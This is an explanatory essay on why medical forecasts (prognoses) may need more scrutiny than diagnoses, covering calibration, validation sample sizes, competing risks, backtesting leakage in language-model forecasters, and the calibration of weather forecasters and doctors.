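# Why forecasts may deserve more scrutiny than diagnoses

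## What forecasts and diagnoses claim, and how each is checked

A diagnosis is an estimate of whether a condition is present now. A forecast, which doctors call a prognosis, is an estimate of whether an event will happen within a stated period. Doctors have always made both. Software now makes both too, often from the same data, and hospitals, regulators and patients have to decide how much checking each needs before they act on it.

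Two programs might analyse a 55-year-old woman's routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. One marks a suspicious area, indicating that she probably has cancer now. The other estimates her percentage chance of developing breast cancer within the next five years. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised a forecasting program, Clairity Breast. According to AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction*, the patient receives the five-year percentage, but the radiologist does not use it when reading the images.

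*Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (Collins, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), the reporting guideline known as TRIPOD, distinguishes diagnosis from prognosis by timing. A diagnostic model relates what doctors know about a patient at the moment of prediction (time zero) to the patient's condition at that moment, which is a cross-sectional relation. A prognostic model relates the same information to a later outcome, which is a longitudinal relation. The period that a forecast covers is its horizon, and it may be six hours or ten years. Without a horizon, a forecast such as "this patient will have a heart attack" cannot turn out false while the patient is alive. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, which replaced the 2015 checklist, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to state the horizon along with the outcome.

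The word "predictive" does not distinguish forecasts from diagnoses. Costa, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* that in statistics and machine learning it covers any estimate of something unknown, whether or not it lies in the future. For example, researchers have built a model to "predict" from an MRI scan whether a rectal tumour carries a particular mutation. The tumour either already carries the mutation or does not, so in the terms used here the model makes a diagnosis. Halligan, Menu and Mallett (2021) observe in *Why did European Radiology reject my radiomic biomarker paper?* that such a model has little value where a routine biopsy gives the answer more accurately.

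Whether a model diagnoses or forecasts also determines what information it may use. Costa and colleagues used survey data on depression from 5,372 pregnant women. The best single predictor of a woman's depression score was her anxiety score, but she reported both at the same time, so a model could use it to diagnose depression but not to warn midwives at the start of pregnancy. Keeping only what a clinic could know by then cut the list of candidate predictors from more than 83 to 15. But the survey was cross-sectional, so even the model they call prognostic learned from depression scores that women gave alongside their other answers. A forecasting model needs outcomes measured later than its inputs, so restricting the inputs to early information is not enough.

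### What counts as the truth

Researchers check a diagnosis against a reference standard, the test or procedure they take as the truth. For a breast lump this is usually a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of the tissue. A reference standard can be wrong, but its result is available soon. Days or weeks may pass between the model's output and the biopsy, and Collins and colleagues advised in 2015 that researchers keep this gap as short as possible and start no treatment during it. The longer the gap, the more the patient's condition can change, so the biopsy may not show whether the diagnosis was right when the model made it.

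No biopsy or other test can check a forecast at the time it is made. Researchers have to follow the patient until the event happens or the forecast period ends. If a woman moves abroad in the second year of a five-year forecast, they don't learn whether the event happened within the five years. If she dies of something else first, the result is hard to interpret because the event can no longer happen.

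### The measures

The usual measures of accuracy are the same for both kinds of output. A worked example comes from Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, who reviewed 32 of them. Their test case is ADNEX, a diagnostic model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation, and a common rule is to consider the advanced one when the probability reaches 10%. Among 894 women, that rule gave these counts:

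| ADNEX probability | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or higher (flagged) | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Below 10% | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 414 of 578, or 72%. This last figure matters most to a patient who has just received a positive result, because she knows that the model flagged her but not whether she has the condition.

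Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. Almost half the women in this group had a malignant tumour. If only 50 in 1,000 had one, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would flag about 48 women with a malignant tumour and about 339 without. The positive predictive value would fall to 12%.

All three figures also depend on the 10% cut-off. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not, because it measures only how well a model ranks people, which statisticians call discrimination. Pairing each of the 434 women who had a malignant tumour with each of the 460 who had a benign one gives 199,640 pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the woman with the malignant tumour the higher probability of malignancy. For ADNEX it was 0.91, or roughly 182,000 pairs. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect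 ranking would give 1.

A model can rank patients well and still give useless probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The AUROC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold. The division would destroy the model's calibration, which is the agreement between its probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives people a 20% probability, about 20 in every 100 of them have the outcome. Even without the division, ADNEX was not well calibrated. Its probabilities for the 894 women add up to about 353 expected malignant tumours, but there were 434, 23% more than expected.

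Even a model that predicts the correct total number of events can be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk and another 100 a 50% risk, so it predicts 60 events. If 30 patients in each group have the event, the total is right but both risks are badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies across the whole range.

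The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 30%, reporting 30% gives her an expected score of 0.21, while hedging to 50% gives 0.25 and rounding down to zero gives 0.30. This assumes that her report doesn't affect the event, which is safe to assume when the question is whether a tumour is already there but may not be when a doctor will act on her forecast.

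None of these numbers is enough to show that a model is worth using. Van Calster and colleagues insist that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful, because usefulness depends on the harm done by each kind of mistake. The 10% threshold for ovarian surgery, for instance, means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one.

The arithmetic is the same if "died within a year" replaces "malignant tumour" in the table. The differences are how long researchers wait before they can fill in the columns and what doctors do to the patients in the meantime.

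### Where the boundary blurs

Forecasts from mammograms are less accurate than diagnoses from mammograms. Santeramo, Damiani and colleagues (2024) compared the two directly in *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting risk?* They ran four programs on mammograms from 1,693 women whose cancer was found through screening in England and from an equal number of matched women without cancer. Each woman had one mammogram from the time of diagnosis and one from three years earlier. The AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 on the later images and from 0.59 to 0.67 on the earlier ones. This difference in accuracy does not mean that the forecasts were harder to check. The researchers knew how every case had turned out, so they could measure accuracy as precisely on the earlier images as on the later ones.

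Mirai, which its developers had trained to assess future risk, performed best at both tasks. Santeramo and colleagues conclude that Mirai works because it finds early signs of cancer, although they could not rule out that the programs were responding to some more general feature of the breast tissue. If their conclusion is right, some of the women predicted to develop cancer within three years already had a small cancer that nobody had noticed.

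Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, found the same overlap in 20,187 Swedish screening examinations. Two of the programs they compared come from the same company. Transpara Detection looks for lesions, and Transpara Risk estimates future risk, using the detection program's score as one of its inputs. The two did equally well at detection, each with an AUROC of 0.92. The risk program did better, 0.81 against 0.76, on the 217 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between two months and two years after a mammogram that radiologists had read as clear. When both programs were set to flag about one in ten of the examinations without cancer, both flagged 84 of the 217, the risk program alone flagged another 24, and neither flagged 104. Wang and colleagues take the 84 as evidence that some of these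 cancers were already visible on the image.

Wang and colleagues left out examinations that lacked two years of follow-up, even though half of their study was about finding cancer that was already there. They needed the follow-up because screening programmes do not biopsy women whose mammograms look clear, so the only way to learn that such a woman had no cancer is to wait and see whether one appears.

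Hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are also hard to classify, because an alert a few hours before the doctors' diagnosis may be a forecast or just an early detection. The workable test is whether researchers check the output against the patient's condition at time zero, which makes it a diagnosis, or against an event by the end of the horizon, which makes it a forecast. The program's inner workings do not settle the question. By that test, Mirai's output is a forecast even when it picks up a tumour that is already there.

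### The case for closer scrutiny, and the rival view

The argument that forecasts deserve more scrutiny than diagnoses consists of three separate claims, and any of them could hold without the others.

Errors in forecasts take longer to surface than errors in diagnoses. A hospital that starts using a five-year risk score today will not know all the outcomes for five years, and by then the developer may have replaced the program. Testing on old records avoids the wait, and Wang and colleagues used images from 2008 to 2016, but such tests show only how a program performs on past patients under past care. The delay should matter less for forecasts with shorter horizons, and it hardly exists for a six-hour forecast.

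A forecast can change the outcome that it is checked against. Suppose the woman of 55 learns that her five-year risk is high, takes a preventive drug and never develops cancer. Her forecast now counts as a miss, although it may have been right about what would have happened without the drug. Researchers call such predictions performative. Telling her that she has a tumour today does not change whether it was there at the time of the scan. A forecast's influence can also make it look better than it deserves, and van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) warn that a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy stays good. Outside medicine, the delay in checking a forecast is easy to separate from its influence on the outcome. A forecast of next month's rainfall takes a month to check but does not affect the rain.

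The remaining claim is that nobody sees the outcome of the decision not taken. A patient considering a treatment would like to know her risk with it and her risk without it, but she will live through only one of the two. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) explains that most models estimate neither of these, but rather the risk under whatever care was usual when the data were collected. QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, gives a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and its developers ignored the statins that patients began taking during those ten years. A low score may therefore mean that a patient is safe without statins, or that similar patients stayed well because they took them. A biopsy result does not have this problem, because it does not depend on which treatment the patient later chooses.

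The rival view is that diagnoses are harder to check than forecasts. A forecast of a clear event by a clear date can be checked on that date (the patient is alive or is not), whereas a diagnosis may never be settled. Croft, Altman and colleagues (2015), who want prognosis to replace diagnosis as the framework for medical decisions, give several grounds for this view in *The science of clinical practice*. Experts redraw the boundaries of diseases over time. Many diagnoses are cutoffs on a continuous measurement. Blood sugar, for example, has no natural step at which diabetes begins, so it may be better to ask "how much have you got?" than "have you got it?" A diagnosis can also be correct by its reference standard and still mislead. A pathologist may correctly find cancer cells in a man's prostate when the cancer is unlikely to shorten his life and surgery would not improve his chances.

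The rival view holds better for some events than for others. People rarely dispute whether a patient has died. But a forecast that someone will develop breast cancer within five years counts as correct only if a doctor diagnoses the cancer, so any problem with the diagnosis is also a problem for the forecast. Croft and colleagues themselves still put diagnosis first when an illness is acute and has a specific treatment. For example, when a feverish child may have meningococcal meningitis, getting antibiotics in time depends on the diagnosis.

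## How long it takes to show that a predicted probability is wrong

A prediction that a patient will survive five years turns out right or wrong, but forecasting models usually give a probability, which a single outcome can barely test. Suppose a model puts a woman's risk of a heart attack within five years at 10%, and the true figure for patients like her is 15%. If she has a heart attack, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 in favour of the true figure, so someone who initially found both figures equally credible should now favour the true one by 3 to 2. If she stays well, as she probably will, her case is slight evidence for the wrong figure, because the probability of staying well is 90% on the model's figure and 85% on the true one.

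The error becomes visible only over many patients. For a test at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the gap (its power), the standard formula for the number of patients is

n = [1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.15 × 0.85)]² ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 316

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. Among 316 patients the model's figure implies about 32 heart attacks and the true figure about 47. If the model were right, chance would push the count to 43 or more only about one time in forty.

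Nothing in the formula depends on whether the 10% refers to the present or the future. A clinic that sees 500 suitable patients a year recruits 316 of them in under eight months. If the 10% was the probability of a tumour that is already there, prompt biopsies settle the matter at that point. If it was a five-year forecast, the clinic has to wait five more years for the last patient's outcome. The same formula gives longer waits for smaller errors and rarer events:

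| Model's figure | True figure | Patients needed | Years to test a diagnostic model | Years to test a five-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 316 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 12% | 1,856 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 3,536 | 7.1 | 12.1 |

Testing the forecast always takes five years longer, but in the bottom row even the diagnostic model takes seven years. Some errors in a forecast can be detected before the five years are over. If a model predicts 500 heart attacks among 5,000 patients within five years and 600 have happened by the end of the fourth, the forecast was clearly too low. A forecast that is too high can take much longer to refute.

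These figures are optimistic because they assume that every patient gets the same probability, that the cases are independent, and that nobody treats the patients differently because of the forecast. Real models produce a wide range of probabilities, and researchers want to know whether they are right across the whole range. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more, for external validation, which means testing a model on patients other than those used to build it. If 10% of patients have the event, the clinic with 500 patients a year needs two to four years to recruit enough patients, and must then wait five years for the last patient's outcome.

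Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat that rule as only a starting point. To show how misleading a small study can be, they simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. They recommend that researchers first decide how precise an answer they need, then calculate the sample size from the model's expected performance and the spread of its predictions.

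Their worked example is a model that forecasts whether a patient in hospital with covid-19 will need ventilation or critical care, or will die. Researchers need 347 patients to get a reasonably precise estimate of its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk. To estimate its calibration slope reasonably precisely, they need 949 patients, of whom 408 have the event. The slope is 1 when the predictions are correctly spread, and below 1 when the high ones are too high and the low ones too low. To narrow the slope's confidence interval from a width of 0.3 to 0.2, they would need 2,137 patients. Researchers can therefore show that a model ranks patients well long before they can show that its probabilities are right. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) likewise found that precise estimates of calibration often need more than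 200 events.

Testing long-term forecasts of uncommon events requires far more patients. According to *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction*, a precise test of the ten-year QRISK3 score in women requires about 24,000 patients, including 264 who have the event. No single clinic could recruit that many, so researchers use national databases of old records.

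### Patients who leave or die first

Some patients move away during a study, and others join so late that the study ends before their follow-up is complete. Statisticians call both groups censored. The usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each patient for as long as researchers can observe her and assumes that her risk afterwards was the same as that of the patients who stayed. This lets researchers test a ten-year forecast without following everyone for ten years. *Effect of competing mortality risks on predictive performance* (Livingstone, Morales and colleagues, 2022) tested QFracture, a British tool that predicts the ten-year risk of broken bones, on the records of 5.4 million people, half of whom had less than six years of follow-up.

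The assumption may be fair for someone who has moved, but it is false for someone who has died. Statisticians call death from another cause a competing risk. Suppose that 20 of 100 kidney patients die of heart disease in the first year, and 20 of the remaining 80 later develop kidney failure. The risk of kidney failure was 20 out of 100, or 20%. If researchers treat the dead as censored, they get 20 out of 80, or 25%, which would be the risk if nobody died of anything else first.

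In *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation*, Ramspek, Teece and colleagues (2021) tested the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which international guidelines recommend, on 13,489 Swedish patients with advanced kidney disease. The equation predicted an average five-year risk of kidney failure of 41%. The observed risk was also 41% when deaths were treated as censoring, which made the equation look accurate on average, but it was 31% when deaths were properly counted as competing events. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predictions, the average predicted risk was 81%, but 58% developed kidney failure. Ramspek and colleagues warn that doctors who rely on the prediction may put patients through unnecessary preparation for dialysis, including surgery on their blood vessels.

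Even with 5.4 million records, whether QFracture appeared to predict too many or too few fractures depended on how researchers counted fractures and whether they allowed for deaths. Livingstone and colleagues counted fractures from hospital records as well as from general practice, and found 4.2 major fractures per 1,000 person-years, where QFracture's developers had found 2.5. By that count, QFracture predicted too few fractures overall. Once the researchers also allowed for deaths, it predicted too many among older people. A pathologist reading a biopsy doesn't have to track later events or allow for deaths, because the result stands even if the patient moves away or dies the following month.

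### What changes during the wait

*Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* (Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues, 2026) used data on men in Turin diagnosed with prostate cancer between 2008 and 2013. Follow-up ended in December 2021, and the paper appeared in September 2026, up to 18 years after the diagnoses. Of the 710 men with complete data, 48 developed metastases within five years and 83 died of other causes first. When the researchers refitted an established American model to these men, its calibration slope was 1.01, close to the ideal of 1. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 1.33, so even after all that time the data could not rule out serious miscalibration.

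Treatment changes over 18 years. Zugna and colleagues point out that new treatments can change how strongly a patient's characteristics predict the outcome and how many patients die of other causes. Short-term forecasts can also go out of date. The covid-19 model had passed a test on 8,239 London patients, but Riley and colleagues wanted a new test because vaccines had since become available. Diagnostic models also become less accurate when patients or equipment change, but a clinic can repeat an eight-month check. A completed check of a five-year forecast can only cover people who received their forecasts at least five years ago, perhaps from a program that has since been replaced.

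Developers face the same lag when they build the models. To estimate ten-year survival, they need patients diagnosed at least ten years ago, and if survival has improved since then, the model will overestimate a new patient's risk of death. One solution is period analysis, which uses only follow-up from a recent window. Someone diagnosed in 2012 might contribute her ninth and tenth years, and someone diagnosed in 2020 her first and second. The result is more up to date but rests on less data, as Booth, Riley and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Temporal recalibration for improving prognostic model development and risk predictions*. They propose using all the patients to estimate how much each characteristic matters, and only the recent window to reset the overall level of risk. *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* extends the method to competing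 risks, but neither version can account for future treatments.

### Testing on the past

Testing a model on old records, called backtesting, avoids the wait for outcomes. It works only if the model receives no information from after the forecast date. Medical researchers sometimes break this rule unintentionally. Livingstone and colleagues note that QFracture's developers had allowed weight, smoking and drinking data recorded after a patient entered the study, as long as it came before any fracture. In their own test, Livingstone and colleagues used only what doctors had recorded before the patient entered.

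The rule is much harder to follow with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which some researchers now use to forecast elections, wars and prices. These models learn from web text, some of which may report the outcome. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, agree that the best test is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, but that can take months or years. Backtests, which use questions about past events, are faster, but Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the model can get the answers.

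The choice of questions for a backtest can reveal their answers. Someone might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A backtest run in 2025 would include that question only if its answer was already known. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the answer had to be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of deduction. They advise keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

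Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded everything after December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology still appeared prominently in the results, although it became famous only with the pandemic. Researchers can't rely on a model's stated training cutoff either, the date after which its developer supposedly added no more text. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. They acknowledge that they have no proof that leaks inflated any published score.

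*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) supplies some of the missing measurements and shows that the usual check for leakage does not work. Researchers normally compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and suspect leakage if the earlier scores are better. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no answer could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, probably because the training text covers the weeks just before the cutoff well and that information goes stale. Zhang and Stadie prove that researchers cannot separate this effect from leakage using forecasts and outcomes alone, however many questions they add.

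The calculations also suggest that a partial leak causes most of the distortion that a complete leak would. An honest forecast of 30% for an event that later happened has a Brier score of 0.49. If leaked text moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the score falls by three quarters, to about 0.12.

To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie deliberately leaked outcomes to a model. They trained two copies of it on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's set. With 64 documents per question, seeing the outcomes improved the average Brier score by 0.063. With one document the improvement was about 0.01, and with none there was no difference.

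They then looked for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff date, which would suggest memorised answers, since performance based on legitimate knowledge should decline gradually. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a drop of 0.078 when they compared it with forecasts that two earlier models from the same family had made in real time. The drop was smaller and not statistically significant when they compared it with other companies' models. They found no significant drop in the other models they tested, although their tests could have missed a small one. On this evidence, backtests are still usable if researchers can compare them with something outside the backtest.

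A backtest of a thousand questions may also provide fewer independent tests than a thousand separate patients would, because the answers to many of them can depend on one event. For example, many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who treated one candidate's victory as certain had a fair chance of beating a more honest rival on all of those questions.

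### Outcomes that arrive sooner

Researchers can also check an earlier outcome in place of the one they care about, but this can miss errors. Ramspek and colleagues tested the two-year and five-year versions of the kidney equation on the same patients. With deaths counted properly, the two-year version was nearly right, predicting 17% against an observed 16%, but the five-year version overestimated by ten percentage points. Fewer patients die within two years, so the flaw had less effect on the two-year predictions.

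When the real outcome is far off, researchers can instead measure how a forecast affects doctors' decisions. Steyerberg, Moons and colleagues (2013), in *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3*, suggest showing a model's predictions to some doctors, chosen at random, and comparing their decisions with those of the rest. This takes weeks rather than years, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is right, because a wrong forecast can influence doctors just as much.

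An early outcome can stand in for a late one only if the link between them is known and stable. To establish the link, researchers have to follow patients to the late outcome at least once, and a new treatment may later change the link.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Some errors are detectable before any outcome is known. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the second figure is lower, at least one of the two is wrong.

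Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested whether the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were consistent. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and rewording a question should not change the answer. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. GPT-4 strongly violated the rule about opposites in 11% of cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in 53%. For Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, the figures were 59% for GPT-4 and 69% for GPT-3.5. Instructing GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut its strong violations of the rule about opposites to 3%, but its strong violations of Bayes' rule rose to 69%.

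A system can be inconsistent and still be good at its task overall. Fluri and colleagues found similar contradictions in Leela, a chess program that plays better than any human. It sometimes gave very different evaluations to a position and its mirror image, although the two are equivalent.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) examines whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. It measures inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could guarantee. For example, a forecaster might give each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election and be willing to buy bets at those prices. A bettor could then sell it a bet on each party that pays $1 if that party wins, collect $1.20 in total, and never pay out more than $1. The paper applies ten such checks to a range of language models and compares the results with the models'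 Brier scores on questions whose answers were known.

The most informative check was whether the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A equaled the probability of both. Violations correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. Other checks were much less informative. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, models that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate. As the researchers say, the overall relationship arises partly because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

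They also adjusted one model's forecasts to remove the contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. Forecasts can be consistent without being accurate. A system that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks, and a model that gives a patient a 10% chance of a heart attack and a 90% chance of avoiding one is consistent whether her true risk is 10% or 15%.

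Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks for long-range forecasts, based on 900 questions about events up to 2028. Anyone can use the checks today to look for contradictions in a model's answers. A full set of Brier scores can't be computed until 2028, when GPT-4o, the model they tried the checks on, will be several generations old.

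## How well calibrated weather forecasters, doctors and AI systems are

Studies of human experts do not show that people who forecast are worse calibrated than people who diagnose. American weather forecasters learned to give accurate probabilities of rain, while doctors in an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability that their patients had pneumonia. If slow checking made forecasts less trustworthy, the forecasters should have been the worse calibrated group.

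### Forecasts of rain

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American experiments and everyday forecasting that weather forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities, which meteorologists call "reliable". Earlier results, reviewed by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) in *Calibration of Probabilities*, had been mixed. In 1951 eight forecasters in Salt Lake City put probabilities on 1,095 twelve-hour forecasts, and across most of the range of probabilities it rained less often than they predicted. Murphy and Winkler found the same bias overall in 7,188 answers from an experiment they published in 1974. Forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and in Seattle gave the probability of rain for the following day, once before and once after seeing a computer's prediction.

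In a study in Hartford, Connecticut, how well calibrated the forecasters appeared depended on whether a trace of rain, which is less than a hundredth of an inch, counted as rain. Over one year they made 3,174 forecasts for six-hour periods and 2,936 for twelve-hour periods, but it was unclear whether they meant to include traces. If traces counted, the six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated and the twelve-hour forecasts were too low. If traces didn't count, the six-hour forecasts were too high and the twelve-hour forecasts were very well calibrated.

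The best results came from routine work. Between April 1967 and March 1968, the US Weather Bureau collected forecasts from sites across the country. Lichtenstein and colleagues plotted a quarter of them, more than 16,800 for each forecast period. For the period immediately after the forecast, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only 3 percentage points. Murphy attributed this to the forecasters' growing experience with probabilities and to their making these forecasts as part of their real job. The second reason looks stronger, because the experiment in Great Falls and Seattle appeared six years later and still showed the old bias.

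### Diagnoses of pneumonia and forecasts of death

Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead observed doctors treating outpatients who might have pneumonia (*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, 1981, reprinted 2009). The doctors overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they recognised that some symptoms were more informative than others and appeared to take proper account of how common the disease was. A model can similarly rank patients well but give poor probabilities.

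Doctors have also done badly at predicting when patients will die. In a study published in 2000, Christakis and Lamont asked doctors to estimate how long the patients they referred to participating hospices would live. According to *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*, the median of 468 predictions was 77 days, and the median survival was 24. Only 20% of the predictions were correct, even with a 33% margin of error, according to *Predicting life expectancy with a long short-term memory recurrent neural network*. Other studies in the systematic review found errors ranging from 86 days too few to 93 days too many, but overestimates were more common.

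These doctors gave a number of days rather than a probability, so their answers show that they were too optimistic but don't strictly measure calibration. A doctor who answered "77 days" might also have thought it quite likely that the patient would die within a month.

Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) measured calibration in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*. For each of 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer, an oncologist estimated how long the worst-off 10% of similar patients would live, how long half would live, and how long the best-off 10% would live. Eventually 86 of the patients died, and the median survival was 12 months. The estimates were well calibrated. For instance, 10% of the patients died sooner than the oncologists had estimated for the worst-off 10%. With only 102 patients, the true figure could be from about 6% to 17%, but an error as large as the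 one in the hospices would have been obvious. Unlike the hospice patients' doctors, the oncologists were cancer specialists, had patients with longer to live, and were asked a question that made them think about a range of outcomes. The study cannot show which of these differences mattered.

Diagnosticians are not reliably well calibrated either. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1962 experiment in which Oskamp gave psychology students, trainees and experienced clinical psychologists 200 personality-test profiles of men in a veterans' hospital, half of them psychiatric patients and half with purely medical problems. The participants judged which group each man belonged to and stated how confident they were. All three groups were overconfident. The students, for example, were 78% confident on average and right 70% of the time. On the easy profiles, however, participants were slightly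 underconfident, averaging 83% confidence but getting 87% right.

Calibration therefore varies widely among both forecasts and diagnoses. Meteorologists make rain forecasts and doctors make pneumonia diagnoses, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of forecasting itself on calibration. In a fair test, the same experts would diagnose a group of patients and predict what will happen to them later.

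### Feedback and its rivals

The usual explanation for the weather forecasters' success is feedback. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, then makes another forecast of the same kind. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a cough without ordering an X-ray may never learn whether it was pneumonia, because the patient may recover either way. If this explanation is right, a next-day forecast is easier to learn from than an unconfirmed diagnosis.

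Experiments support the idea that feedback improves calibration. In 1958 Adams and Adams asked people whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and how confident they were. After each of five daily sessions, 14 participants saw how their confidence compared with their accuracy. By the fifth day, the gap between confidence and accuracy had shrunk by an average of 48%. Among six people who saw only a tally of their answers, with no indication of which were right, the gap grew by 36%. In another of their experiments, people who had received this feedback on several tasks were better calibrated on a new task than a control group was.

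Oskamp trained some of the students in a similar way, showing them their calibration after every 50 profiles. Their calibration improved because their average confidence fell from 78% to 74% while the accuracy of their diagnoses stayed at 68%.

In both experiments, participants saw their stated confidence set against their results. Seeing outcomes alone may not be enough. Palliative care staff see many deaths, often soon after predicting them, but they still fail to predict many that are imminent. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* covers 1,833 patients with advanced cancer in the PiPS2 study. When doctors predicted that a patient would die within a week, they were right 77% of the time, but they predicted only 37% of the deaths that occurred within a week. If a doctor checked only her predictions of imminent death, her forecasting would look more accurate than it is.

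Some of The Weather Channel's forecasts were badly calibrated, even though the American broadcaster and website got fast feedback. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 of its forecasts for 42 American locations with what happened. The channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, but it rained on only about 271 of those occasions, or 5.5%. Its near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

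Bickel and Kim suspect that the forecasters' software caused the errors. The forecasters could not set the percentage directly, so they changed a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the percentage. A daily record of errors can improve forecasts only if someone examines it and can change how the forecasts are made.

Another possible explanation is that experts overstate a risk when missing it would be worse than a false alarm. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that forecasters overstate the chance of rain because people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella unnecessarily. A doctor may likewise overstate the chance of pneumonia because missing it would be worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. But she could report her actual estimate of 10% and still order the X-ray, just as surgeons consider the advanced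 ovarian operation at 10%.

The consequences of mistakes explain the hospice forecasts less easily. Those doctors underestimated the risk of an early death, so optimism would have to be the less serious mistake. That is possible, since bad news is hard to give, but the same explanation could account for errors in either direction, so it needs independent evidence about the consequences. Researchers could test it by paying experts according to a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, and seeing whether the bias disappears.

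Another rival explanation is neglect of the base rate, or how common the outcome is in general. Suppose 5 in 100 outpatients with a cough have pneumonia, and a certain crackle in the chest is four times as common in those with pneumonia as in those without it. About 17% of the patients with the crackle have pneumonia. A doctor who forgets that pneumonia is uncommon and starts from even odds will estimate the chance at 80%.

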